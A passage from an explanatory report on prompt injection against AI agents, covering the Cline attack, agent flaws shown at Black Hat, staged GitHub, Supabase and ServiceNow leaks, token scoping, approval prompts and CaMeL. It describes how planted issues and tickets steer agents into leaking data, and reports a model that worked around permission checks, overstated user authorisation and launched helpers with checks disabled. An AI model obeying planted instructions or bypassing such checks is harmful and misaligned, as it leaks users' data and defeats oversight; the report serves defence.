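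The evidence is strongest for the last steps of the attack. According to SafeDep's summary, the official security advisory confirms that an unauthorized party obtained a publishing token and released the package. The connection to the issue title comes from Khan's investigation. Snyk treats it as established, but the security company Socket called the cache poisoning "suspected" in a headline listed by the AI Incident Database. The attack probably began with a deceived agent, but the advisory's account of the theft doesn't depend on that.

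The harm is much less doubtful. Developers who installed the update during those eight hours got software they had not asked for. AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Clinejection* puts the number of affected machines at about 4,000, though it is a wiki and a weak source for a precise count. The attacker could presumably have used the same script to install something that stole passwords or files.

### The coding agents at Black Hat

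In August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated related flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, three coding agents that companies can run in automated workflows. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged obtained secrets from the vendors' own repositories, using the agents' default configurations. This test was more realistic than Noma's because Meged had not set up the targets himself. But he is a researcher, and his demonstration is not evidence that criminals had used the flaws.

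A single malicious GitHub issue could be enough to start an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. The possible effects included running the attacker's code on the workflow's machine and stealing credentials. What went wrong differed between the products, and PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* gives the main failure in each:

- **Claude Code (CVE-2026-54316)** leaked data through an internet domain on its list of permitted addresses. The attack began with prompt injection, so the agent was a confused deputy when it used the workflow's rights on the attacker's instructions. The permitted domain was a gap in the filter on outgoing traffic.
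- **Gemini CLI** executed code before its sandbox had started. That is a sandbox bug, which developers can fix by changing the order of those steps, however easily the model can be deceived. CVE-2026-12537, the other identifier from this research, appears to cover it.
- **Codex** kept an attacker's instructions from one pass of a workflow to the next. This resembles the stored instructions in the ServiceNow demonstration. It is a confused deputy failure if the later pass follows the instructions and has rights that the attacker lacks. Keeping untrusted text between passes is a separate fault in the workflow.

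eSecurity Planet reports that all three vendors released mitigations, including several patches from Anthropic. Patches can permanently repair a startup sequence or an address filter, but they can't guarantee that a model will ignore the next hostile issue. PointGuard AI says that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Meged disclosed the flaws, which leaves open the possibility of isolated attacks.

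### Injection attempts and similar incidents

Researchers keep finding new ways to deceive agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. There is less evidence of what attackers achieve. In April the security company Forcepoint described ten prompt-injection payloads on the open web and called the technique "actively weaponized". Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for it. A hostile web page is evidence of an attempt, but the attack works only if an agent reads the page, follows its instructions and has permissions that are useful to the attacker.

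Surveys don't settle the question either. Kiteworks cites a Gravitee survey in which 88% of organizations running agents reported a confirmed or suspected related security incident during the past year. That figure combines the two, and a related incident need not involve injection or a misused credential.

In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* reported that the cloud company had sent other people's AI agents prompts seeking local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud had used the prompts to combat abuse of its services, and said it would stop. An agent that complied might hand over data that its user could read and Alibaba could not. Alibaba's response confirms that it sent the prompts, but they were only attempts unless an agent obeyed them.

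Several larger incidents from the same autumn look similar but have a different cause. Coding agents put more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organizations in public GitHub repositories (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). Developers had asked for before-and-after pictures of a change. GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach images to a pull request, so the agents created public repositories to hold them. Heaton (2026) notes in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that no attacker was involved, so the agents were not confused deputies.

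In other incidents the attacker ran the agent, so the agent was doing what its operator wanted, and a company can be the victim of such an attack without having an AI agent. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used agents to automate more than 100 attacks and compromised 27 organizations. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity blocked an agent that was looking for its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

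### What changed between 2025 and 2026

| Case | Credential | Entry point | What started the agent | Effect | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three demonstrations, May to November 2025 | a user's | issue or ticket | a user's request | private data copied to the attacker | none, staged |
| Cline, February 2026 | a workflow's | issue title | the opening of the issue | unauthorized release that installed OpenClaw | Cline and developers who updated |
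| GitLost, July 2026 | a workflow's | issue | the assignment of the issue | private README posted publicly | none, staged |
| Coding agents, August 2026 | a workflow's | issue or repository file | an automated workflow | researcher obtained vendors' secrets | no widespread attacks confirmed |

The agents in the 2025 cases used the access of the person they were helping, while those in 2026 used access that a team had given to an automated job. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in build systems, describes how such an agent inherits a token from its workflow while also reading issues and comments from anonymous users. The token gives the agent access to the repository, and in some configurations the agent can also start further workflows.

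A workflow may still depend on one person's credential. In GitHub's documentation, the example for accessing another repository uses a stored secret labelled "PAT", the usual abbreviation for a personal access token. Once someone has created the token, the workflow can use it on every run, including runs that a stranger triggers. The token's owner may not know about a particular run.

In Invariant's demonstration, nothing happened until the owner asked the agent to look at the issues, as BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI Integration Allows Attackers to Access Private Repository Data* notes. Cline's agent started as soon as a stranger opened an issue. In GitLost, assigning the test issue started the agent, but sources disagree about who assigned it. Levi writes that a GitHub automation did, whereas mcp.directory's *GitLost* says the researchers did it themselves. Someone who assigns an issue just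 to get it handled may not realise that this starts an agent. Levi also reports that the attack worked with other triggers.

Starting the agent automatically helps the attacker in two ways. Nobody is there to refuse a tool call, whereas users of Claude Desktop and Cursor could. The attacker can also choose when to run the agent and try again with different wording, which is how Noma got past the model's safeguard. Repeated attempts on a public repository leave a trail of strange issues that a maintainer could notice.

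These 2026 cases all come from software development, mostly on GitHub, where strangers can easily file issues and researchers can publish the records of their tests. So they are poor evidence of whether agents that work with databases or service desks have also moved from users' credentials to automated ones.

The Cline attack had real victims, but it harmed them differently from the attacks demonstrated in 2025. The developers who received OpenClaw had installed an update from a supplier whose triage agent had probably followed a stranger's instructions. They had not connected an agent to a private database or asked one to read a ticket. None of the real incidents described here includes a confirmed theft of private records by the method that Invariant, General Analysis and AppOmni demonstrated, in which the agent itself delivers the data to the attacker.

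## Would narrower credentials have prevented the leaks?

Narrower credentials would have stopped all three leaks as the researchers staged them, because none of the users' tasks required the data that leaked. But narrower credentials would not make an agent safe if its task requires it to read a stranger's text, use private data and write where the stranger can see the result. Any token that allows that task also gives the agent enough access to leak the data.

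### Whose fault is a broad token?

When Invariant Labs published the GitHub attack, some developers denied that it was an attack. One commenter on Hacker News argued that anyone who gives a model a credential should expect it to do whatever the credential allows. GitHub already offered fine-grained tokens for single repositories, and the attack would have failed with one of those. The flyingpenguin blog post *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* makes the same argument more scornfully. It points out that the attack also requires a user who turns off the confirmation prompts or clicks through them, and it concludes that Invariant had presented a bad configuration as a critical vulnerability.

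The critics are right about how tokens work. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a formal treatment of how authority passes between programs, sums up the usual rule as "Possession implies usability", meaning that whoever holds a token may use every right in it. The rule doesn't require that an action be based on the authority of whoever requested it. Even a careful user can't add that requirement to an ordinary token. They can only limit what the token allows, and Hardy's parenthesis about the statistics file applies to the rights that remain.

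The two sides were also closer on the remedy than the critics' tone suggests. Invariant Labs' first recommendation was to limit an agent to the repositories it needs. It added that token permissions often impose "rigid constraints", and used this to argue for dynamic rules and its own product. In the discussion, Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but said people want general agents without having to unlock each repository separately.

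### Why people issue broad tokens

Several commenters admitted to issuing broad tokens themselves. One gave up trying to find the combination of permissions a job required. Another couldn't find a setting that included their own repositories but excluded their organizations' repositories. A third reported that Google's coding agent Jules had requested access to everything their account could do, so they created a second GitHub account with access to only a few repositories. Someone then pointed out a settings page where they could have restricted Jules directly. These are anecdotes, but the last one shows that even a user who makes an effort to limit access can miss the narrow option.

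Setup instructions can favour broad access too. The Supabase guide that warned about hostile support tickets also told developers who registered an OAuth application by hand to grant write access to every available scope, because the server didn't yet support finer control. MCP has a similar fallback. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol explains that a general-purpose client lacks the information to choose among them, and leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user. It advises keeping the list short, but if a server publishes a long one, clients will request all of those scopes by default.

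Broad permissions are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) reports that 97% of non-human identities have excessive privileges, though Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software. All three figures cover service accounts or automated jobs in general rather than AI agents specifically, but agents now use these kinds of accounts and workflows.

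Agents also tend to use more privilege than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a weaker one would have been enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training models to use more powerful tools only as a last resort. That could reduce accidental overreach, but it is a weaker defence against prompt injection because the injected text can lead the model to think the powerful tool is necessary.

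### Rerunning the three attacks

The results here follow from each system's access rules, not from repeat experiments.

Parkinson and colleagues count about 40 tools available to an agent with a classic GitHub token and its "repo" scope, including 16 that can make changes. The token works on every repository its owner can open, but summarising one repository's issues requires only two read-only tools and access to that repository. With a fine-grained token that could only read *pacman*, Invariant's agent could not have opened the private repositories and would still have answered the owner's question about the issues. Formal's *Pulling on the thread of MCP risks* reaches the same conclusion for a token limited to public repositories.

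The owner might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires write access to *pacman*. An issue filed by a stranger could then lead the agent to change the game's code. No private data would leak, but this would still be an exploit because the stranger has no right to change those files.

In the Supabase case, the *support* role would have stopped the assistant from reading *integration_tokens*, and read-only mode would have stopped it from writing to the ticket thread.

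Supabase's read-only mode still lets the model read the secrets, and it doesn't restrict other tools that could send them out. If the developer had also connected Cursor to GitHub, the attacker could have used the injected message to request the tokens in a public comment. If the assistant could make web requests, the attacker could also have had it send the tokens to an address they control. A developer who only wants to look at tickets could combine both restrictions and lose nothing, but an assistant that drafts and posts replies couldn't run in read-only mode.

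Putting the two ServiceNow agents in separate teams would have kept the first from copying INC0000001 into another ticket, and it would not have required changing anyone's rights. AppOmni recommends this separation but acknowledges that some risk remains, because a successful injection can still do anything the agents in one team can do. A team whose job includes both reading and updating tickets would still have all the capabilities required for the attack.

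A stricter alternative is to run the task with only the rights that the administrator and the ticket's author share, R(admin) ∩ R(author). The author couldn't read INC0000001, so no agent working on the author's ticket could have read it either, whatever tools it recruited. This goes further than the remedy that Siu and colleagues imply. They suggest that a confused agent should have acted with its user's permissions instead of its own, but Costello's agents were already doing that.

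The rights that the ticket's author and the administrator share may be too few for the job. The author can presumably read their own ticket, so the agent could summarise it, but perhaps only staff can set its category. ServiceNow would then have to allow that one action separately. Tasks that involve several tickets are harder. If two customers can each read only their own ticket, the rights that both of them share with the administrator don't cover reading either ticket, so the agent would have to start afresh for each one.

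*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. Let C₀ be the authority at the origin of a request and C₁, C₂ and so on the authority at each later step. If every step can only keep or reduce what it receives, then

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Cₙ,

and the last program in the chain can do nothing that C₀ did not allow. If the programs also hold no authority of their own outside such chains, no confused deputy is possible.

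To use this result against prompt injection, a system has to choose the right origin for the chain. If the chain starts with ServiceNow's administrator, C₀ = R(admin), which includes reading INC0000001, so the attack breaks no rule. If it started with the ticket's author instead, C₀ would be R(author) and the read would fail. The system would have to treat the ticket as a request from its author, even though the administrator started the task and the author never contacted the agent.

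| Case | Narrower credential or setting | Where the demonstrated leak stops | What an attacker could still attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | token that can only read *pacman* | reading private repositories | distort the summary the owner receives |
| GitHub | token that can read and write *pacman* | reading private repositories | change the public project's files |
| Supabase | *support* role | reading *integration_tokens* | copy other customers' messages into the ticket |
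| Supabase | read-only mode | writing to the ticket thread | send the tokens out through another tool |
| ServiceNow | separate teams | copying the text into the attacker's ticket | use any tool in the first agent's team |
| ServiceNow | rights shared by administrator and author | reading INC0000001 | only what the author could already do |

### One public repository and twelve private ones

Suppose a developer, Maya, has one public repository and twelve private ones. A stranger can read the public one and file issues on it. If Maya's agent has a token for all thirteen, instructions planted in an issue can trick the agent into exposing the contents of the private ones.

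Her first task is to summarise the public repository's issues. Her second is to fix a bug reported in one of them, using test code from one of the private repositories, and to post an explanation on that issue.

| Task | Repositories needed | Private repositories exposed with the broad token | Private repositories exposed with a token for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise public issues | 1 public | 12 | 0 |
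| Fix a bug with private test code | 1 public, 1 private | 12 | 1 |

Without scoping, the exposed actions are those in R(c) but outside R(u). Scoping the token reduces them to those in N(t) but outside R(u). For the first task, that leaves nothing private to steal. For the second, it protects eleven repositories but leaves one exposed, which Maya can't remove from the token without making the task impossible. Limiting the agent to the rights she shares with the issue's author would also make the task impossible, because the author can't read the test code.

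Cutting the number of exposed repositories from twelve to one is a large improvement, unless the attacker wanted that particular one. But that count covers only a single run. The planted issue stays on the public page, so if Maya carries out twelve such tasks, each with a different private repository, the agent may read the attacker's instructions each time, and all twelve repositories could leak. Letting each token expire after its task wouldn't prevent this, because the next token allows access to whatever the next task needs.

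Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) prove in *DelegateGuard* that this limit applies to any access check that ignores a message's content and length. If such a check lets an agent post a harmless comment on a public page, it must also allow a comment containing a secret, because both comments come from the same agent, have the same declared purpose, and go to the same place.

They also tested a system that derives an agent's permissions from the user's task and checks each action outside the model. The system reduced the number of attacked workflows in which a small open model leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine, and it blocked no legitimate work. All nine leaks came from code review, the only kind of workflow whose normal output was a public comment. In a separate test, one unneeded web address in the list of permitted destinations let 30 of 45 attacks through.

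### How an agent can get a narrower token

With OAuth, the user approves a list of scopes, such as reading files, and an authorization server issues a token limited to them. Formal points out that permissions can be only as fine-grained as the underlying service allows. Another weakness is that users often approve the scopes when connecting a tool, before anyone knows what tasks the agent will get.

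OAuth token exchange lets software trade one token for another, such as one that works at a different service. PolicyLayer recommends it when an MCP server has to call another service for the user. An agent that delegates work to a helper could also use it to get a weaker token for the helper. Kolhe notes that the holder of an ordinary OAuth token can't narrow it without going back to the authorization server. Newer formats called macaroons and biscuits let the holder add restrictions that later holders can't remove, but in March 2026 no major identity provider supported them natively.

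Auth0's *Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks and How to Fix Them* describes permissions that last for one task. The agent starts with none. When a user asks for a summary of the day's Slack messages, the application creates a task identifier and gives that task permission to list channels and read messages. It deletes the permissions when the agent finishes. A developer can also limit a task to posting in one channel.

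The application sets these permissions before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote, but it has to predict what the task will need. Maya's agent might not learn that it needs the private test code until it has read the bug report, and the report could then influence any request for more access.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent has a small baseline of rights and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Borrowing uses up a budget, and more powerful rights use more of it, so the model can compare how much different plans would use and return rights it no longer needs. They present this as a research agenda and have not yet shown how well it works.

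### What MCP requires of a token

MCP's rules about tokens mostly concern where software may use them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional. A server that runs on the user's computer and communicates directly with the client program should take its credentials from the local environment. The rules are stricter for servers that accept OAuth tokens over the web. The client must specify which server a token is for, and the server must reject any token issued for a different server.

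The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also prohibits token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to another service. If an MCP server needs data from a payroll system, for example, it must obtain a separate token for that system. Otherwise the payroll system might accept a token meant for a different service, and its logs could attribute the request to the wrong program.

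These rules would not have stopped Invariant's attack, because the agent used the owner's token at GitHub, which had issued it, and the token allowed every request. The protocol also lets a token's scopes grow over time. When a token lacks a scope, the client can ask the user to approve a broader token, and it is supposed to request the old scopes along with the new. This keeps the user from losing access partway through a job, but the token tends to accumulate all the rights that past tasks have needed.

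The MCP documents' section on the "confused deputy problem" describes a different flaw. Some MCP servers act as proxies and use a single client identity at an outside service for all their users' programs. After a user approves access once, the outside service may store a cookie in the user's browser and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can register their own program with the proxy and send the user a link. When the user clicks it, the cookie counts as consent, and the attacker receives a code they can exchange for access.

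A proxy can fix this by asking the user to approve each new program separately. The attack doesn't involve a language model, and the fix doesn't protect against instructions in a GitHub issue. A developer who follows the section carefully could reasonably but wrongly think they had fixed the problem in the three demonstrations.

Many servers don't use OAuth. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found OAuth on about 30% and fixed tokens or API keys on another 29%. Many others exposed their tools with no authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, but the first study is probably the better guide to how common OAuth is because its sample is much larger. *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run system commands and required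 no login, so an attacker who can reach one doesn't need to deceive an agent.

### Agent identity in 2026

Standards bodies and vendors are also working on how an agent should identify itself. The July 2026 version of MCP made six changes to authorization, which clarify how existing OAuth practice applies when one client deals with many servers. Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, that none of them introduces a fundamentally new concept. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) lists what the specification still leaves to server operators: agent identity, authorization of individual requests, delegation and audit. Tigera is a vendor, but its list is consistent with Tabata's account.

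*MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes a separate MCP extension from June 2026, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets a company's identity provider centrally grant access to approved servers. This could stop employees from connecting agents to unapproved services, but many companies would probably approve GitHub and Supabase.

Parkinson and colleagues report that industry guidance now recommends giving each agent its own identity and scope. An administrator could then give the agent fewer rights than its user has, and logs could distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. *Delegation Without Trust* also requires that every agent's authority be cryptographically traceable to a person's grant. That would help investigators after an attack, but it would not have prevented the ServiceNow one, because both agents' authority came from the administrator and the trace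 would have confirmed this.

Surapani and colleagues explain that such a record leaves out where information came from and where it can go. They call a map of this a provenance graph and distinguish it from a delegation graph, which shows who gave authority to whom. Scopes, token exchange and agent identities belong to the delegation graph. In the ServiceNow test, that graph leads from the administrator to the two agents, and only the provenance graph shows that the instruction to read INC0000001 came from someone who couldn't open it. They argue that a system should consult both graphs at each tool call, and they list enforcement at the moment of the call as one of the main unsolved problems.

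## What else can stop the misuse when an agent needs broad access?

When an agent needs broad access, the most reliable protection is a fixed rule enforced by ordinary software outside the model, although such rules also block some legitimate work. Approval prompts and better-trained models make an attack less likely to succeed, but a distracted user can approve a harmful action, and enough attempts can get past the model. These measures leave the credential unchanged and matter most for tasks like Maya's bug fix, where even the narrowest usable token lets the agent read private test code and post on a public page.

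### Asking a person first

Claude Desktop, Cursor and ServiceNow's supervised mode can all wait for the user's approval before making a tool call. The table lists the calls this would have covered in each demonstration and what an attentive user could have noticed.

| Case | Call that reads the private data | Call that leaks it | Visible clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | open a file in another of the owner's repositories | open a pull request on *pacman* | personal details in the proposed README |
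| Supabase | query *integration_tokens* | add a message to the ticket | tokens in the message |
| ServiceNow | read INC0000001 | update the description of INC0000002 | another ticket's text in the new description |

Most of these calls look like ordinary work on their own. Coding agents routinely open files and propose changes, and service-desk staff routinely edit tickets. An approval prompt can show the tool and the values in the call, but not whose text led the model to make it. The GitHub owner could have become suspicious if they had wondered why a question about *pacman* required a different repository. At the pull request, the owner would have had to read the proposed text closely enough to find a salary in it. A ServiceNow administrator would have had a better chance of noticing the misuse, because an agent that only has to categorise a ticket has no obvious reason to rewrite its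 description.

There is little evidence on how carefully people read these prompts. Neither Invariant Labs nor Supabase gives a figure for how often users approve calls without reading them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a proposal from the company SentinelAI, cites a 2016 article on "security fatigue" for the claim that people approve warnings by reflex when they see too many. That article predates language-model agents, but there is little reason to expect people to be more patient with an agent that makes dozens of calls an hour.

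Tallam and Miller suggest asking for confirmation less often. Under their scheme, an agent could read public or openly shared data without confirmation. A change within the user's own environment would need a quick confirmation if any value in the call came from an untrusted source. Anything irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as an email or a payment, would need stronger approval. Invariant's pull request and the reply in the Supabase ticket would fall into this strictest group. The ServiceNow update might not, because editing a ticket looks like an internal change. Whoever set up the scheme would have to remember that the person who filed the ticket can read it.

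Approval is also useless if a setting skips the prompt. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for every tool that can change records or send email, but warns that a ServiceNow system property can override it. The property is false by default. If an administrator sets it to true, any agent with one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously.

Occasionally the agent gets around the check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes rare cases of the model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and says the model was trying to finish the user's task. These cases involved no attacker, but an approval step is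 a poor defence against attackers if the agent can switch it off.

### Filters and warnings

Developers can also try to stop the planted text from influencing the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of doing this without retraining the model. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so that the model can more easily tell where it came from. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the outside text. Another method uses a separate model to remove instructions from the text before the agent reads it.

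Supabase's warnings around query results work much like spotlighting, and they reduced the risk without removing it. The company had tested them on less capable models, which are easier to deceive, to make sure even those would not fall for the attack.

Invariant reports that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed its GitHub issue. It doesn't name the detectors, and it sells a competing product, but the result is plausible. The issue contained a friendly request for a section about the author, which would have been a legitimate instruction from the repository's owner. A detector that examines only the wording can't determine whether the writer was entitled to ask. The ServiceNow test is weaker evidence about detectors because the product's protection was on but may only have logged the attempt.

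Google combines several of these measures in Gemini to give attackers more obstacles. It trains the model on hostile examples, runs classifiers on incoming content, adds text that reminds the model to attend to security, removes suspicious links, and asks the user to confirm some actions. Removing suspicious links can stop an agent from sending data to an attacker's web address, but it would not have affected Invariant's attack, which sent the data out through a pull request on GitHub.

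### How well current models resist

Claude 4 Opus followed the instructions planted in Invariant's GitHub issue in May 2025. Models have improved since, but results vary so much between types of test that no single number describes a model's resistance.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | email task, attack refined after each failure | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | same | 53.6% |
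| Claude Opus 4.6 | restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 949 attacks on a team of agents | 36.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | same | 1.5% |
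| GPT-5.5 | same | 0% |

The Gemini figures come from Google DeepMind's research, as reported by SecurityWeek. The attack generated candidate texts, discarded those that failed and developed the promising ones until one worked. The Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the rate at the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%. The results for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come from tests with 200 attempts per scenario, as reported by Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.

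In September 2026 Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 were more mixed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. The three demonstrations used tools and outside content, so a good score on direct attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist them.

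The last three rows are from an independent test by Peters-Gill and colleagues. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard benchmark with 97 harmless user tasks and 35 attack goals, so that several agents shared the work. They measured a success rate of zero for attacks on GPT-5.5, but they caution that the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak, and they cite a large adaptive test in which every frontier model failed at least sometimes. A low rate may also reflect a less capable model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded 2.1% of the time, but that model completed only 27.8% of the harmless tasks, so it may often have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions.

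### What a low rate means over many attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't affect the chance of the next success. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If Fable 5's 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, an attacker has about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and a 56% chance in 200.

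Real attempts are not independent. Attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface start at a 17.8% success rate, from which the formula predicts a rate above 99% after only 24 attempts. The measured rate was still 78.6% after 200. One likely reason is that the model consistently resists attacks in some set-ups and fails easily in others, so repeating an attack in a set-up where it resists adds little to the success rate. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure, as in Google DeepMind's test, has a better chance on later attempts than on the first.

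Attackers can spread their attempts over many victims instead. If a thousand projects run similar agents and an attack works on 0.41% of them, the expected number of successes is about four, whether or not the attempts are independent. So a success rate low enough to reassure the owner of one repository may still be acceptable to an attacker who doesn't care which repository the data comes from.

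### One repository per session

A flow rule is a fixed limit, enforced outside the model, on where data may go or which tool calls may follow others. Invariant proposes a simple one that lets an agent access only one repository per session.

The software that enforces the rule records the agent's calls. When a call involves a repository, the software compares the repository's owner and name with those in earlier calls, and blocks the call if either differs. In the demonstration, the agent first read the issues on *pacman* and then opened a private repository. The software would have blocked that second step because it involved a different repository, even if the planted issue had completely convinced the model.

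The rule protects the private repositories without a narrower token, and the owner can still work on any of them in a separate session. It doesn't stop an issue from leading the agent to damage *pacman* itself. It also covers only the GitHub calls on its list, so an agent with a database or email tool would need rules for those too.

The rule would also block legitimate work because it applies regardless of why an agent needs a second repository. It would block Maya's bug fix, which uses private test code to repair a public project, and an agent that copies a setting between two private repositories, although the copying involves no stranger's text and makes nothing public. A developer could instead block public posts only after the agent has read both private data and a stranger's text. That would allow the copying task, but Maya's agent still couldn't post its explanation.

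Rules of this kind depend on details of the service. Limiting an agent to one ticket per task would have stopped the ServiceNow attack, but it would also have blocked any job that compares tickets. Such a rule is harder to apply to Supabase because harmless and harmful queries all went to one database through one tool. The software enforcing the rule would have to examine the SQL to determine which tables each query used.

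### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), allows more varied tasks by tracking where each piece of data came from. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent between two models, one that controls the tools and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

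1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before the agent fetches any outside text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables whose contents the privileged model doesn't see.
3. If the plan requires someone to understand a text, the interpreter passes it to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a name or a summary.
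4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the values in the call and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

Nikolaou and colleagues describe a plan that reads a channel's messages, finds Bob's email address in them and sends him the time of a meeting. A hostile message can't add a step to this plan, because the privileged model never reads it. But it could trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan would then run as written and send the meeting time to the attacker. The labels are meant to prevent this. They record that the address came from an untrusted channel, and a policy can refuse to send anything to such an address.

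CaMeL's labels are also called "capabilities", but they serve a different purpose from the references that Hardy wanted programs to pass to one another. A CaMeL label stays with the data after a program has read it.

### The GitHub attack under CaMeL

In a repeat of Invariant's demonstration, the privileged model would receive only the owner's request to look at the open issues on *pacman*. A reasonable plan would fetch the issues, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the summary to the owner. The planted issue would reach the quarantined model, which can't open a repository or a pull request. The attacker could still distort the summary. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary may even repeat a hidden instruction, which the user might then carry out by hand.

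Maya's bug fix is a harder case because the plan itself has to include reading the private test code and posting on the public issue. An attacker could leak the test code without adding a step, by getting the quarantined model to put it into the explanation. Whether CaMeL stops this depends on its policies.

One suitable policy compares readers. Let *r*(v) be the people who may read a value *v*, and let *A* be the audience of the page where the agent wants to post it. If the agent makes *v* from several other values, *r*(v) contains only the people who may read all of them. The policy allows the post only if

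A ⊆ r(v).

Only a small set of people may read the private test code, and the same restriction applies to any explanation that the quarantined model writes with the code in its input. Anyone can read a public issue, so the policy blocks the agent from posting either one there. The check doesn't need to recognise the code in the explanation, so it avoids the limit that Tran-Truong and colleagues proved for simpler access checks.

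The policy would also block an innocent explanation, because that derives from the test code too. Maya could write the explanation herself or approve an exception. Approval is more useful here than in Claude Desktop, because the software can show her that the comment contains material from a particular private repository and is about to become public.

CaMeL also depends on the user's request being trustworthy. If Maya pastes a stranger's issue into her own prompt, the privileged model reads it and may follow any instructions in it when planning.

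### When one agent gives instructions to another

Running CaMeL on every agent separately does not always protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-5.2, each with its own CaMeL planner. A user asked the first agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. That agent got the data from a database agent, then passed the summary to a notification agent as part of an instruction. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email a copy to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their original plans, but the notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

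Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which the receiving planner can read, and a separate one for data, which it can't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its labels when it moves between agents.

Costello's ServiceNow attack differed slightly because the planted ticket first had to get the categorising agent to look for help. Using CaMeL on that agent alone would probably have prevented the attack, since a plan to categorise a ticket wouldn't include editing another one. In a similar test, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that ordinary CaMeL stopped all five attempts to redirect a database agent. Multi-CaMeL would matter if categorising tickets normally involved sending their text to a second agent.

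### Results and costs

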